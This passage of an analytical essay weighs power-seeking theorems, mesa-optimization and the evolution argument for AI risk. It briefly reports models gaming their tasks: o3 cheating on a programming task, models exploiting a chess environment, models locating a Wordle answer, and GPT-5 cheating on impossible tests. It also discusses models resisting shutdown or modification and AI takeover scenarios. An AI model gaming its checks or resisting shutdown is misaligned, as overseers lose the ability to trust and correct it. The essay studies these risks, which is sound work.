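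For practical reinforcement learning, the paper gives examples but no general theorem. The examples use rewards that give each type of item a fixed value. DQN never leaves the first room under any of these rewards, so swapping the items' values can't send it elsewhere. A hypothetical better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If its agent stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will send the agent out to get the sword. This assumes that the algorithm can learn to fetch the sword and will do so whenever the sword is worth more.

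The rest of their argument is conjecture. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that they can train for many different tasks. They also speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will give agents internal goals that vary with the reward, and that for most rewards these agents will seek power.

Poor exploration can reverse the tendency as well as weaken it. An appendix to the first paper describes an agent that can go left or right, with an astronomical number of possible actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, nearly all lead to a single final state, but one action leads to a second and one to a third. An optimal agent therefore has more power on the right, where it has three options instead of two. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly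 never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has only one option on the right and has more power on the left.

The prediction also depends on whether one reshuffles preferences over actions or over final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves, and all but climbing down are fatal. An agent with arbitrary preferences among the moves will usually choose one of the other four and die, but an agent with arbitrary preferences among final outcomes will usually climb down, because nearly all the outcomes require being alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice. To apply the theorem to a trained network, one has to know which kind of preference training has given it.

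### Goals that fit the training record

Turner had argued by 2022 that a trained agent usually doesn't pursue its reward, and the second paper acknowledges in a footnote that it uses "reward function" loosely. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to avoid the problem by counting goals the agent might have learned instead.

Krakovna and Kramar call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was optimal for it. In the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end were both training-compatible. They then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. The agent has never visited the states it can reach from there, so reshuffling their rewards doesn't make a goal incompatible with training.

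If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit repeatedly gives a goal that makes it avoid shutdown. The agent can now collect the larger reward many times by staying on, whereas before it could collect it only once, by shutting down. If n states can play this role, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine such states, at least 90% do.

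How many states qualify depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it needs k steps to reach a state where it can then stay, the state qualifies when

γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ) > 1

With γ = 0.9, the state can be up to 22 steps away, and with γ = 0.99, it can be up to 459 steps away. A more patient agent therefore has more reasons to stay on.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned some goal, not necessarily getting its training reward, and acts optimally on it when it faces the choice about shutdown. They also assume that this goal is a random one of those compatible with training. Their list of simplifying assumptions that they would like others to relax includes both that the agent learns a goal and that the goal is random.

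Their setup also makes shutdown unattractive before any counting starts. No reward can be negative, and the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If the agent could instead spend the rest of its time in a neighboring state, then with γ = 0.9 it would choose shutdown only if the shutdown reward were at least ten times that state's reward per visit. In the first theorem, by contrast, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the shutdown reward forever.

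The assumption that rewards are chosen at random is harder to defend. If engineers trained an agent to accept shutdown in a million varied situations, and it did so every time, the theorem would still treat all arrangements of rewards over the new states as equally likely. The million examples would have no effect on the prediction. The same reasoning would imply that a network trained on 992 addition problems won't learn to add, because most functions that fit those problems get other sums wrong. Training might still fail to teach an agent to accept shutdown everywhere, but an argument for that would have to be based on how networks generalize.

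### Why a count is weak evidence about a trained agent

Turner and colleagues knew that their counts weren't probabilities. They wrote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Suppose engineers choose one of the six arrangements in the table, with shutdown in place of death, and that 95% of the time they choose one of the two that make shutdown best. Four of the six arrangements still favor staying on, but an optimal agent stays on only 5% of the time. Turner and colleagues also wrote that people may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't measure that difficulty.

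The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning the numbers favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He argues that a system able to learn values from reasonably good training data is in a similar position.

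His other example challenges how the theorem divides up the possibilities. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so engineers could make agents safe by telling them about it. But if a sensible agent would see that these states are much the same and value them alike, we can predict little about what it will do by counting states, and this applies to the theorem's original count too.

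A defender can plausibly answer that a single shutdown state really differs from the many things an agent might do while running. But this answer relies on an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

Turner came to a similar view of his own work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that thinking of reinforcement learners as reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. The essay mainly criticizes the counting argument for deceptive AI, but his objection also applies to the theorems, since they count reward functions without accounting for which ones training favors. Hubinger's reply about counting programs instead of functions doesn't answer that objection for the theorems, because they give every reshuffled version of a reward function the same weight.

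### From useful power to catastrophic power

Even if we could estimate well how many agents seek power, we wouldn't know how much power they seek. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that lack such concerns or readily override them.

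In Thorstad's view, the theorems don't show that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone, and Turner and colleagues offered the step from one to the other only as a conjecture. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

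Thorstad's argument is weaker when he uses a chatbot's answers to suggest that advanced systems will have the right concerns. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer sooner, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But a model can correctly describe what people want and still do something else, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's programming task. Cheating on a test is still far from seizing power, so o3's behavior doesn't establish the claim about catastrophe either.

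Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea, partly in answer to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He drops rewards and Markov decision processes and considers an agent that maximizes expected utility over final outcomes. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated utilities is more likely to choose the situation with more power. The agent may also accept some risk or sacrifice to get there.

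Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

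The ranking becomes more informative if an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome. But whether the agent tries to gain that power also depends on how good its present prospects are. Suppose it values absolute power at 0.99 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values its present prospects at 0.3, it will try when its chance of success is above about 30%. If it values them at 0.9, it needs a chance of about 91%. Tarsney adds that if powerful AIs live among many others that can resist them, the theory may be of little use in predicting their behavior.

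He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, or that an agent that seeks power must take it from others. He notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof of catastrophe, but it helps only if the 50% is an estimate for the agents people will actually build, and his theorem doesn't provide such an estimate.

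### If every policy were optimal

If training always found the policy with the highest possible reward, and every trained agent pursued its goals perfectly, a few of the objections would disappear. No agent would get stuck in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge or overlook a rare action, and Tarsney's assumption that agents maximize expected utility would be true.

Thorstad's objections would all remain. Engineers would still choose rewards deliberately instead of shuffling them, and one could still change the count by splitting shutdown into many states. An optimal agent that cared about people would still refuse to rob a bank. Turner's objection to treating reward as the agent's goal would also remain, because a policy can earn the highest possible reward in training and still have a goal other than reward.

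Showing that SGD falls short of the optimum also doesn't refute the theorems, because the 60% agent falls short too and has the same tendency to survive as an optimal agent. Falling short matters when it keeps an agent from learning how to bring about the outcomes in question, as with DQN. That protection weakens as exploration improves, and engineers are trying to improve exploration.

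## Whether falling short of the optimum makes a system safer

DQN never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so it can't gain any power available in the other rooms. An optimist could conclude from cases like this that if training doesn't reach the best-scoring behavior, the harmfulness of that behavior gives us no reason to expect harm.

The inference is valid, but it removes only one reason for worry. Suppose someone expects a runaway truck to end up in the river at the bottom of a hill, then learns that it will stop partway down. Whether anyone gets hurt now depends on what is there. Similarly, someone who drops the argmax argument should return to whatever probability of harm they had before hearing it, which needn't be low.

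Two arguments for risk still apply when training misses the optimum. One is that nobody knows what the system will do or want instead. The other is that a trained system may itself search for high-scoring plans, and a poor search during training doesn't imply that the system's own search will be poor.

### From unavoidable errors to loss of control

Maier and colleagues give a very general version of the first argument. They agree with the critics that training doesn't reach the optimum, and they conclude that this is dangerous. Their Objective Satisfaction Assumption, which they reject, is

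f_out ∈ argmin over all functions f of L(f)

where f_out is the function that training delivers and L is the loss on the situations the model will meet after deployment. This holds only if the approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all zero, which almost never happens in practice.

Training does fall short of the optimum, but that proves little about danger. A spam filter that misfiles one message in 10,000 also falls short, and we can't tell from the size of an error whether it is harmful.

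They next argue that the objective also doesn't match what the developers want, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and often contradict each other. This claim is hard to dispute for a general-purpose system.

The next step in the argument is from small errors to harmful ones. M is the proxy score, G is how well a network does what its developers want, and ξ is the discrepancy, M − G. Suppose we take all the networks that training might produce and keep only the share α with the highest M. Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which suggest that what happens as α shrinks depends mostly on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

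For example, suppose a network can score 100 either by being extremely good or by having an extremely large discrepancy. If one network in a million is that good and one in a thousand has that large a discrepancy, nearly all the networks that score 100 do so because of the discrepancy. If the two probabilities were swapped, nearly all of them would be extremely good. The selected networks are worse than average only if large discrepancies also tend to come with low quality, as when a model wins approval by hiding its mistakes.

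Nobody can measure these tails in advance, because nobody can write G down. Maier and colleagues still call the harmful case a "plausible default", because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But the number of directions doesn't determine how likely very large discrepancies are. The theorems also hold only for particular families of distributions and in the limit as α approaches zero, and the paper offers no way to tell what α a real training run corresponds to. The falling gold scores in the overoptimization experiments are better evidence for this step than the theorems.

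In the last step, which leads to loss of control, Maier and colleagues argue that optimization favors resisting human control because systems score higher if they stay running and are hard to modify. This is a claim about what scores best. Predicting that models will behave this way also requires showing that training would reach such behavior, but their first step was that training falls short of the optimum. They add that developers can't reliably train the behavior away, because they can't specify it exactly and nothing guarantees that the model would comply. But much of the good behavior of today's models is fairly reliable without any guarantee. Their stronger evidence comes from controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid being shut down or modified.

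They propose stopping training early or limiting the size of models to leave a safety margin. So they agree with the optimist that less optimization is safer, but disagree about whether training falls far enough short of the optimum without these measures.

### What a local search finds first

A more detailed version of the argument concerns systems with goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, and they summarize the relationship like this:

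θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective, O_base, while the network picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Because training scores only the policy, networks with different O_mesa get the same score if they behave the same way.

The aims are therefore undetermined even if training solves its half of the problem perfectly, as Turner's motive objection implies. But Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to think that falling short of the optimum makes a system less safe. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the current state of the others, so a part that is useful only in combination with others tends to develop late.

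Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded in training for clean floors. To pursue the proxy goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner, it has to predict how its actions affect the dust. To pursue clean floors by collecting dust, it also has to know how collecting dust affects the floors, and that knowledge is useless until it can collect dust. On this argument, a system would become competent at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps become better aligned later. A robot at the first stage might clean well in training and then, in someone's home, vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

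If this is right, stopping early, the remedy that Maier and colleagues propose, could leave a system with worse goals. Both views could be right in different cases. Less training limits how far a system exploits the flaws in a badly flawed objective, but when the objective is good, it may leave the system pursuing something else.

Hubinger and colleagues call their argument informal, and it fits today's language models poorly. The argument expects a detailed understanding of what people want to develop last, but pretraining gives these models that understanding before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. They still may not pursue what they understand people to want.

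Local search may also prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Training can reach one only if performance rises more or less steadily on the way there. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. An optimist can cite this as a specific reason to expect training to miss a high-scoring solution.

### The evolution argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the best-known case that training instills the wrong aims. Its main example, which Turner also used, is that evolution selected for genetic fitness but people mostly pursue other things. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, until new technology made fast food and Oreos possible. A small gap between what people pursued and what helped them then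 became a big one. He expects something similar to happen with AIs that seem helpful today.

This argument doesn't assume that training reaches an optimum. The page *Why does gradient descent matter?* on the book's website describes what engineers get as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, grants that evolution proves the weak claim that selecting for something can produce a creature with other goals, but denies that it tells us much more. Evolution selects genomes, and a genome has to specify a brain that will develop in an unknown environment. Few if any genomes could reliably make adults want something as abstract as genetic fitness, so evolution's failure to find one may be little evidence of how hard it is to instill a goal by adjusting a brain directly, as training does. The post compares evolution's task to producing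 an AI with the right goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticized the use of evolution to predict sudden jumps in AI ability. One of his points also applies here. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but when they die that learning is lost and only a slight change in the mix of inherited traits carries over, whereas SGD keeps every update. Another post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to the work of breeders, who select for the traits they want. Christiano has suggested that carefully breeding humans for friendliness might keep working until they were far more capable than anyone alive today.

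Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but think the main difference makes AI more dangerous. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the book's online supplement, notes that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so the simplest way to make people look friendly was to make many of them really friendly. Gradient descent has far more room. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, over 1,000 times as much as the genome. It could store a vast number of patterns of friendly conversation without being friendly.

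Hubinger and colleagues discussed the same bottleneck in 2019 but concluded that a tight limit favors mesa-optimizers, because a procedure for finding good plans takes up less room than the plans themselves. Gradient descent sets the weights directly, so it lacks this particular pressure. The difference that makes real friendliness less likely may therefore also make the system less likely to pursue any goal single-mindedly, and the book's conclusion depends on the system doing so.

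Other critics object to the book's suggestion that an AI's preferences might differ each time engineers trained it, and cite evidence that training is more regular. In 2018, Draxler and others found that separate training runs of a network tend to end at solutions connected by a path along which the loss stays low. Moschella and others reported in 2022 that separately trained networks often represent their inputs so similarly, apart from a change of coordinates, that researchers could join parts of two networks without further training.

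These results are good evidence against the idea that training picks a network almost at random. They are weaker evidence that two runs would behave alike in new situations. In the earlier linear model with two weights, all the zero-loss solutions lie on one straight line, yet they can disagree widely about a new input. Training that gives consistent results could also produce the same wrong goal every time. That would still be easier to deal with than goals that vary unpredictably from run to run, because engineers could study the problem in one model and expect to find it in the next.

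Engineers can also test a model in many environments and retrain it when something goes wrong. Defenders of the book reply that engineers can't test the most important case, in which the model really could take over. A capable model might recognize a simulated opportunity as fake, and giving it a real one would be too dangerous. This seriously limits testing, but it doesn't show how a model would behave in that case.

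A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restated the argument without evolution. We can't tell from a network's low loss how the network achieved it, so without further study we can't confidently predict what it will do in situations unlike its training. This is correct, but it supports only uncertainty. Predicting disaster also requires assuming that the system will pursue its unknown aims forcefully.

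### Search by the trained system

AlphaZero combines a trained network with a powerful search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores hundreds of continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. It then favors the move it explored most. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favors, so over time the network's move probabilities come to resemble the results of the search.

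The tree search is direct optimization, since it compares options in the position at hand. The network's guesses are learned habits that approximate it. In 2017, DeepMind measured how well AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, played with and without the search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, nearly equal to that of the program that had beaten the European champion two years earlier, so Turner was right that such a network is very good without its search. With the search, the rating was 5,185. By the Elo scale's formula, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

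Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a search without anyone writing one. Suppose there are N situations, each requiring a different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidates in half. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that applies x bits of search in whatever situation it meets, and training divides the remaining bits among the N situations. Each situation then gets

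(P − f(x))/N + x

In the model in "Risks from Learned Optimization", training has P bits of optimization power. It uses f(x) of them to build a search process that contributes x bits in every situation, and divides the rest evenly among the situations. If P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice with two situations is x = 1, which raises the total for each situation only from 5,000 bits to 5,000.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 50, which raises the total from 100 bits to 125. Search therefore becomes more valuable as the environment gets more varied. But the model assumes that SGD will find the best x. The paper also says that training needs a steady path to a mesa-optimizer, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

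Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, may have made the path to learned optimizers easier. The book's supplement estimates that Llama 3.1 405B can perform only about 500 operations in sequence for each token, because it has 126 layers of about four steps each. To compute for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A chain of 10,000 tokens would allow up to five million operations in sequence. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that being able to save and recall information would make learned optimizers more likely.

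With this extra room, a model can list several approaches, work through one, notice that it fails and try another. Maier and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers told models to beat a chess engine. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment after inferring that they couldn't win legally. This looks like a search for ways to achieve a goal, as does the behavior of the models that kept playing Wordle until they discovered where the solution was stored.

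A model's search over plans is usually much smaller than AlphaZero's search over moves. A model that picks the best of eight plans applies three bits of optimization, but ten such choices in a row select one sequence out of about a billion. Developers can also add a search outside the model with best-of-n sampling.

The criterion a system uses to judge options matters as much as how much it searches. AlphaZero's code always evaluates positions by the chance of winning, but nothing comparable forces a reasoning model to rate its plans by one fixed standard, or to carry out the plan it rates highest. Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible programming problems, which would be strange if its only goal were to pass the tests. The models of 2025 and 2026 do search at run time, but what they search for seems to depend heavily on what people ask of them.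 Reading their reasoning can't fully settle this, because it may leave out what determined the answer.

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the "wild guess" that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, and add that this was harder to say of the models of 2025. So they don't claim that language models were deep planners all along.

A system can also be safe only because it pursues its goal badly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well and earns a high reward. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning and look for a better way to destroy things. The optimist is right that the robot's mistake protects people, but the protection ends when the robot discovers the mistake,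 which can happen without further training.

### Whether training has to succeed or fail

Some risk arguments assume that training optimizes well. In Cotra's scenario, for example, training teaches a model called Alex to mislead its raters because doing so earns more reward. Other arguments assume that training falls short of the optimum and leaves the system with a goal that nobody chose. A critic might object that people who make these arguments can claim to be right whether or not training optimizes well.

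A speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes both kinds of claim. He says evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet human motives contain no concept of it. He also says anything that optimizers don't explicitly value will disappear as they get more powerful. These claims are compatible because the first is about the process that produced the agent and the second is about the agent's own choices. In the notation of Hubinger and colleagues, training can fall short of the maximum on the first line while the agent comes close to the maximum on the second.

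One still has to explain why a process too crude to instill the intended goal would produce an excellent planner. The usual answer is that training corrects planning mistakes more reliably than mistaken goals. A robot that can't predict where dust will go loses reward in every house, while one that wants dust instead of clean floors loses nothing until it meets a potted plant. This is plausible if training includes no potted plants, but engineers can add some, and in the coin experiment a few corrective examples were enough.

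It is inconsistent to predict that an agent will seize its reward because training optimizes reward, and also to claim that training failed to make the same agent care about reward. An agent that training has made want reward may well seize the rating software, but one that training has made want dust will do so only if that helps it get dust.

Similarly, people can consider AI dangerous whether training optimizes well or badly, but they can't treat both findings as additional evidence of danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if training optimizes well and 20% if it optimizes badly, and considers the two equally likely. Their overall estimate should be 30%. Learning that training optimizes well should raise it to 40%, and learning that it optimizes badly should lower it to 20%.

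Someone can consistently believe that training falls short of the best possible score and still produces a dangerous system. On this view, training works well enough to produce a capable system that can search for plans, but its score doesn't determine what it aims at. In some situations unlike its training, the system pursues its aims hard enough for the difference between them and what people want to do serious damage, and its developers don't find the problem in time. The wrong aims can come from a flawed objective, if training goes far enough that exploiting the flaw improves the score, or from a proxy the system learned during training.

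This position doesn't require training to reach a global optimum, so the critics' point about SGD doesn't refute it. Capable systems exist, and experiments with coins and colored gems show that a system can score well while pursuing the wrong aim. It is much less clear that systems like today's have aims stable enough to pursue hard across very different situations, and GPT-5's sensitivity to its instructions suggests that at least some don't.
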